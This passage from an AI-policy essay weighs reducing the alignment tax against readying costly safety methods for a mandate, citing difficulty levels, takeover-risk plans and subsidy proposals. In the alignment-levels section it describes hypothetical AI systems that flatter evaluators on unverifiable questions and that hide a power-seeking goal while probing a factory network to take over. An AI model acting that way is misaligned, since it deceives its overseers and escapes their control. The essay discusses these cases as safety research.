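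Alexander and Krishnan disagree about disclosure, testing and audits, and neither estimate includes the cost of a high-tax method. OpenAI's expanded monitoring added about 20% to the compute it covered, while weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary models. A reader could therefore accept Alexander's figure and still think that a mandate for sparse models would be ruinous. Someone persuaded by Krishnan's argument might also prefer one expensive but automatic safeguard to dozens of cheap reviews.

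### Subsidies, purchasing and foreign rivals

A government that won't mandate a costly safety method could pay part of its cost. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recommends rewarding safety while mandates have little political support in the United States. One proposed reward is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive. OpenAI once promised a safety team 20% of the compute it had secured and, by his account, gave the team 1–2%.

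Arbel also proposes a credit for customers who use AI systems with a safety certificate, perhaps 10% of the price. If certification requires a method that raises the price from 100 to 130, the credit brings it down to 117. In the first section's example, three developers would accept increases of 5%, 10% and 20%, so only the third would adopt the method. A 20% credit would bring the price down to 104, and all three would adopt it. But a method that made the price 100 times as high would need a credit of about 99%, so the government would pay nearly the whole price for every customer.

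For very expensive methods, it makes more sense for the government to be the customer. It could promise to buy a system with strong guarantees for a few critical uses, such as controlling a power grid. Developers would then have a reason to finish the method, and the government would learn what it costs before deciding whether to require it more widely. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, used government purchasing power in a similar way.

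Seat belts are an encouraging precedent. Ford offered them for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its competitors. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and let other companies use the design, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars. Legislators could require belts partly because someone had already shown they worked. Arbel thinks AI still lacks an equivalent of the seat belt and hopes subsidies will help produce one.

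As with the subsidies AE Studio proposed, companies might claim the money for capability research. Arbel proposes audits, and argues that companies already have so much incentive to invest in capabilities that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest credit would be irrational. But a company wouldn't need an elaborate scheme to claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway, and the government would then pay without getting any more safety.

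Customer credits can influence companies abroad, an advantage over rules for domestic developers. Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. The 1970 emission limits also affected foreign companies, because Honda had to meet them to sell cars in the United States.

This works only on companies that want American customers. A foreign government could train a model for its own use, and a foreign company could keep its best system for internal research. People could also download a model from abroad and run it without a certificate. A mandate would then apply only to the developers within its reach, and the others could overtake them.

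A small alignment tax makes little difference to a country with ten times its rival's compute. But if a mandated method needs 100 times as much compute, that country can build only what its rival could build with a tenth of its own compute and without the method. Such a general requirement would be hard to sustain without the rival's agreement. Alexander notes that even Pause AI, which he considers the most extreme group calling for a pause, mainly asks for an international pause enforced by treaty. Governments would need a way to check each other's compliance, and chips that report their location could help.

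## Which assumptions favour each strategy

Preparing a method for a mandate makes sense only if the lowest alignment tax of any adequate method is more than developers will accept voluntarily but less than a government can impose. A mandate is unnecessary if the tax is below that range, and can't help if it is above the range until someone lowers the tax. The choice therefore depends on how hard alignment is, how much political will there is, and how many years researchers have.

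### How the required tax changes with capability

Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions express the required tax as the ratio of total safety investment to total capabilities investment. If the world has spent $100 billion on a technology's capabilities and needs to have spent $10 billion on its safety, the required tax is 10%. Leike's measure counts only the extra compute needed to run the system, but a safety method that is expensive to run will usually raise both measures.

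Most problems are neither permanently solved nor permanently unsolved. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled signal, are close to a permanent solution, but they still make every message slightly longer. Even in computer security, many weaknesses have a clean fix. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects a typical curve to settle at some lower level after its peak.

He thinks the height of the peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives. If capabilities improve in large jumps, almost all additional work might have to go into safety for a while after each jump. If the required tax climbed from 2% to 60% over ten years, researchers would have time to develop methods, but if it climbed that far in six months, the world would have to use whatever methods were ready.

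The length of the peak comes third. People may accept a large tax once but not every year, so a short peak suits a temporary mandate. The long-run level comes last. It matters because competition eventually has time to wear down any arrangement with too high a tax. An emergency law might get the world through a peak of 80%, but a permanent tax of 80% would need a permanent law and permanent enforcement. Lowering the tax is therefore especially valuable for whatever part of it remains after the peak.

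Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak midway through a technology's development, because a weak technology needs little safety work and a mature one has already had most of it. At maturity, the tax covers only using the technology safely. Before then, it also includes unfinished safety research. The tax could instead peak several times, or never rise above its long-run level if safety research finishes early.

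For AI, he thinks the requirement is probably highest when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, or somewhat better than people at nearly everything. This fits the general argument. Today's systems can do limited damage, and people can still check much of their work. Vastly superintelligent systems would presumably arrive after most of the safety research, some of it done by earlier AI systems. In between, a system could be capable enough to cause a catastrophe before anyone knows how to make it safe. He also thinks the trade-off between capability and safety is unusually changeable in AI, since a specific advance can alter it.

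The curve is an informed guess that nobody has measured. If it is roughly right, taxes measured on today's models are a poor guide to the peak. Even if Anthropic's 1% figure for screening conversations is accurate, it is almost no evidence of how large the tax would be for aligning a system that is better than its developers at research. The argument also complicates preparation, because some safety work may be impossible until systems reach a certain capability, so even a ready method may need more work when the peak arrives.

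### Where cheap methods stop being adequate

The alignment tax also depends on what kind of method would be enough. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) expands on an informal scale by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. For each level, it describes the technique that would be sufficient to align transformative AI if alignment were that hard.

| Level | What would be enough |
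|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful RLHF |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which an AI system adds to the human feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved with the help of AI researchers |
| 6 | Oversight that also examines the model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
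| 8 | A theory of how systems generalise, worked out in advance |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's leading models |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Up to level 3, developers can rely on how a system behaves when people or other models evaluate it. Companies already use RLHF because it improves the product, so the alignment tax at these levels is small or negative. Developers could still fail through carelessness, but they wouldn't need a breakthrough to succeed.

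Above level 3, good behaviour is not enough. The follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), gives the example of an assistant that always tells the truth when somebody can check its answer. A user asks whether a new economic policy will raise the budget deficit. No expert can work this out, so the assistant gives the answer its evaluators would like to hear. Better oversight might catch this, for instance by testing the assistant in situations where it thinks it can lie without being caught.

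At level 6 the problem is worse. The follow-up describes a hypothetical system that plans factory schedules and whose goal is to get more computing power for itself. It produces excellent schedules, passes up small chances to cheat, and quietly studies the factory's network until it is sure it can take over. It wouldn't lie about the deficit, because the lie would eventually be discovered. Behavioural tests can't distinguish it from an honest system, so somebody has to examine its internal workings.

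Martin thinks the difficulty jumps between levels 5 and 6 and again between 7 and 8. He assumes that from level 8 on, systems suddenly become much more capable and methods that worked on weaker ones stop working. A method that seemed ready after researchers tested and costed it on today's models might then be useless.

According to the follow-up, research and verification become much more expensive at higher levels. At the low levels, a developer can check its work with tests of truthfulness and refusals. At the high levels, it might need long, realistic simulations and tools for inspecting the model, and could still end up falsely confident.

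A reader objected that automation could make this increase less steep. For example, Constitutional AI is more complicated than plain RLHF but may not take much more human effort, because a model supplies some of the feedback. The follow-up's author agreed that partial automation could change the costs significantly. But if AI systems do the alignment research, someone first has to align those systems well enough to trust the results, so automation lowers the cost only if aligning them is easier than the work they take over.

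A higher level doesn't always mean a higher tax. Martin says interpretability research could turn out to be easier than scalable oversight, even though he places it at a higher level. Anthropic's probes already show that a method can examine a model's activations, as a level 6 method would, with very little compute. However, they detect questions about weapons, which is much easier than detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions. Researchers may find methods at levels 4 to 7 with a low enough tax for developers to adopt them voluntarily, though improving RLHF alone won't produce such methods.

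The worry that RLHF hides problems is more serious at higher levels of alignment difficulty. If the difficulty is at level 6, better RLHF could speed up the release of a system that only looks aligned. The follow-up suggests asking whether companies would develop such a method anyway and whether researchers need it as a step towards something better.

### How much political will there is

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how hard people with power try to prevent an AI takeover. In futures with more political will, there is also more time.

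| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years of lead |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months of lead |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

He estimates the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He has since said that political will might reduce the risk by less than these numbers imply. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but their order is plausible even to someone who would choose much smaller numbers.

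Under Plan D, a method with a high tax has almost no chance. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines the small team having 3% of the company's compute. One reader thought 0.3% more likely, since the company wouldn't value the team's work as highly as its other research. The same reader argued that almost every useful safety measure changes how other people work, though the team could probably monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact. A method that uses 1% of the company's compute could therefore fail because it annoys the engineers. Lowering the tax under Plan D has to include reducing how much cooperation the method needs from people outside the team.

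Under Plan C there is no mandate, but the company can use its lead for safety work, like Redwood's careful developer. If it is six months ahead and has four months of work left, it could adopt a method that doubles the time this work takes. That is a 100% tax, which no company would accept on its main product for years. But the company would not have time to invent the method, so someone must have done so beforehand.

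Advance preparation may be most valuable under Plan B. The government can require American developers to use an expensive method, but one to three years is probably too short to develop one from scratch. Under Plan A, a ten-year agreement would leave time to do much of the work after it is signed, when government money and better models to study would make the research easier. This is a strong objection to preparing for Plan A today. Early work still gives the later programme more time to fix what goes wrong, but it matters less than under Plan B.

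Greenblatt thinks most effort should go towards Plans C and D. This favours methods with a low alignment tax, and high-tax methods that a company could use briefly, over methods that need a law. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* had less hope for Dalrymple's approach, because of its high safety tax, than for weaker control methods with a lower tax. The reader argued that only methods that developers deploy in time count. Another reader agreed, but pointed out that alignment plans differ enormously in how useful they could be. The best plan to pursue might then be one that works in only a minority of futures.

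An expensive safety method can be worth developing even if it is unlikely to be adopted, provided it would reduce risk enough. Suppose a cheap method has a 60% chance of adoption and would cut the risk of AI takeover by 2 percentage points. An expensive method with a 10% chance of adoption has the same expected benefit if it would cut the risk by 12 points. But this supports the expensive method only if there is some reason to expect such a large reduction, and most expensive methods have so far been tested too little to provide that reason.

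Plan A, the plan described in the most detail, comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. He doesn't expect it to be solved in time under current conditions. Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

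One reader of the scenario understood its authors to expect the treaty to fall apart eventually. If so, permission to extend the pause may be worth little, and the long-run tax matters again. A method with an 80% tax could protect people for ten years and then be abandoned when the agreement ends. Researchers working under a temporary mandate would need to use that time to lower the tax to a level developers will accept afterwards.

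Another reader worried that rules for giant computing clusters wouldn't be enough, because somebody could publish an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. Many more people could then build a dangerous system without using the required safety method, so a mandate for any expensive method would be far harder to enforce. A different reader thought this unlikely because most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Kokotajlo's group also proposes slowing algorithmic progress. If the worry is justified, it weakens the case for any method that relies on a mandate, but a method with no alignment tax might still spread without one.

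Some readers wanted more than ten years. One said we might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and would use the time to make people more intelligent first. AI Futures Project includes a stricter Plan S for people with views like this and accepts that it might be better than Plan A. At levels 8 and 9, the extra time may matter more than any method researchers could prepare today.

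### When one company has solved the problem

If a careful company finds a way to align its most powerful system, it still has to deal with competitors that haven't, and its options depend on the size of the alignment tax.

If the solution has a low alignment tax, the company that finds it can give it to everyone. Competitors will probably use it, and the world ends up with many powerful AI systems that are all aligned. If the tax is high, competitors in a close race will decline the solution, and at least one of them may build a system that nobody can control.

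The company could try to stay so far ahead that this doesn't matter, but the alignment tax would reduce its lead. If it has three times its competitor's compute, a tax of 100% leaves it with effectively 1.5 times as much (3 ÷ 2). A tax of 1,000% leaves it with only about 0.27 times as much (3 ÷ 11), so its aligned system would be the weaker one.

If a company's alignment solution has a high tax, somebody has to stop competitors from building powerful AI systems without it. A government could bar them from building such systems or require everyone to use the solution. The company could also sabotage its competitors, for example by hacking their systems, but this would be illegal and could start a serious conflict if the competitor were in another country. So even a well-intentioned company with a working solution may need a mandate, unless the solution has a low tax. This is perhaps the best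 argument for continuing to reduce the tax after the technical problem seems to be solved.

### Spending money when laws are out of reach

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) asks what governments can do when stricter rules are politically impossible. He suggests a Global Alignment Fund to pay for alignment research, which he defines broadly enough to include AI control and defences against jailbreaks.

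Fox thinks this research is easier to agree on than regulation. Most politicians oppose engineered pandemics and cyberattacks on power stations, and the research wouldn't force companies to change their products. Countries without leading AI companies could also contribute, perhaps in return for access to models.

Increasing alignment spending would also be cheap. Fox estimated in early 2025 that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, about 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists had invested in AI start-ups in 2024. He calculated that 11 governments could increase alignment spending almost tenfold by contributing 1% of their research budgets, or a little under $4 billion a year. Fox admits that his estimate of current spending is rough, but only a large error would affect the argument.

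The proposal helps with both strategies, because public money could pay for making safety methods cheaper and for developing expensive ones that companies have little reason to work on. If a mandate is unlikely, the fund should presumably spend more on cheap methods. But it would also be one of the few organisations able to keep expensive research going until the politics changed.

Fox doesn't assume that alignment is solvable. He thinks that if a large research effort failed, policymakers would at least learn something important. They might, but failure is often hard to interpret, because alignment may be impossible or the fund may have chosen the wrong projects. Success could also mislead policymakers if it came only on weaker systems. The results would be more informative if the fund decided in advance which ones would count as evidence that alignment is too hard.

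### An invented comparison

Suppose that developers will voluntarily accept an alignment tax of up to 5%, and that a mandate could impose one of up to 100%. The lowest tax among adequate methods is 20%, 80% or 1,000%, depending on how hard alignment is. Suppose also that research can reduce any of these three taxes tenfold without making the method less safe. All numbers in this example are invented.

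| Original tax | Without the reduction | After the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Needs a mandate | 2%, so developers adopt it freely |
| 80% | Needs a mandate | 8%, so it still needs a mandate |
| 1,000% | Too expensive even for a mandate | 100%, just within a mandate's reach |

The same tenfold improvement removes the need for a mandate in one case, saves money without changing who uses the method in another, and makes a mandate possible in the last.

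With time added to the example, a team needs two years to reduce the tax tenfold and three years to make a method ready for a mandate, and can't do both at once. Any mandate comes just before dangerous systems arrive, so it can't give the team more time, and the team can't use an unready method to comply with it. The team doesn't know how hard alignment is, and gives the 20% method a probability of 30%, the 80% method 40% and the 1,000% method 30%.

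Reducing the tax succeeds only in the 20% case, so it has a 30% chance of success, with or without a mandate. Preparing succeeds in both the 20% and 80% cases, but only if there is a mandate. If *m* is the chance of a mandate, preparing has a 0.7 × *m* chance of success. If there is time to do both, the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7 × *m*.

| Years available | Chance of a mandate | Reduce the tax | Prepare for a mandate | Do both |
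|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% or 50% | 30% | 0% | No time |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 7% | No time |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 35% | No time |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 7% | 37% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 35% | 65% |

If the team has three years, preparing costly methods for a mandate is better than lowering the alignment tax only if the chance of a mandate is above 43%. With five years, doing both is best. With less than two, the team can't finish either and would do more good by helping developers apply existing methods.

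The 43% threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. It falls to 21% if the attempt to reduce the tax works only half the time. It also depends on how hard the team thinks alignment is. A team that thinks alignment is either fairly easy or extremely hard might give the 20% and 1,000% methods a probability of 50% each. With three years, reducing the tax then has a 50% chance of success, and preparing can never do better. A team that gives the 80% method a probability of 80%, and the other two 10% each, should prepare if the chance of a mandate is above about 11%.

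Time and political will also tend to occur together. Greenblatt's Plan A has a lot of both, and Plan D has little of either. If those are the most likely futures, the team will mostly be in the top row of the table, where it should reduce the tax, or the bottom row, where it should both reduce the tax and prepare costly methods. Only preparing costly methods is best in between, in something like Plan B.

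### Objections to each verdict

Reducing the tax is the better strategy for the 20% method, unless a mandate is very likely. The most serious objection is that the reduced method may not stay adequate. If more capable systems need three times as much protection, the 2% tax becomes 6%, which is above the 5% limit developers will accept. Developers may also use the improvement as a reason to take more risk. These are good reasons to keep working after the first success and to choose methods that could still help above level 3. But they don't make preparing for a mandate the better strategy when one is unlikely, because the prepared method would then protect nobody.

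Preparing the 80% method is the better strategy if there are at least three years and a reasonable chance of a mandate. This assumes that its tax can be reduced by no more than a factor of ten. A sixteenfold reduction would bring the tax down to 5%, and Anthropic reduced the compute for its classifiers by a factor of nearly 30. Those classifiers perform a narrow task, so expecting the same reduction for an explanation of how a whole model works would be optimistic. Still, anyone who prepares an 80% method should first check for an easy way to greatly reduce its tax.

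The highest alignment tax the government will accept in a mandate matters just as much. If that limit is 50%, preparing the 80% method is useless unless its tax is lowered, while a version reduced to 8% is well within the limit. A lower tax could also make a mandate more likely, because companies have less to lose. Suppose the chance of a mandate is 20% at a tax of 80% and 40% at a tax of 8%. Lowering the tax and preparing for a mandate then gives the method twice the chance of adoption that preparing alone does. Preparing alone is therefore the right choice in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the government is willing to mandate a method with a high tax and there isn't time to lower it.

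The 1,000% method needs both kinds of work, at least five years, and a mandate. If researchers reduce the tax only ninefold, to 111%, the government won't impose it and all the preparation is wasted. Someone who could do equally good work on lower-tax methods should probably do that, unless they are confident that those methods are inadequate. The case for the 1,000% method is strongest if Plan A happens and alignment is around level 6 or 7, where an adequate method might exist but carry a high tax.

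It usually makes sense for a team that wants to do both to reduce the tax first, unless a mandate looks close. If the team runs out of time after two years, it has still succeeded in the 20% case, whereas a team that prepares first and stops after three years has succeeded only if there is a mandate. Reducing the tax after preparing may also change the method enough to require new tests, which would waste some of the preparation.

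Neither strategy helps much if alignment is at level 1, because developers don't need a costly method. Martin would then give more resources to misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics. The strategies also do little at levels 9 and 10, because a cheaper or readier version of today's methods still wouldn't work. Giving up in these cases is a problem because nobody knows the level in advance. At the hardest levels, Martin would still test leading systems and develop ways to look inside them, because clear evidence that alignment is out of reach could persuade people to stop building more powerful AI.
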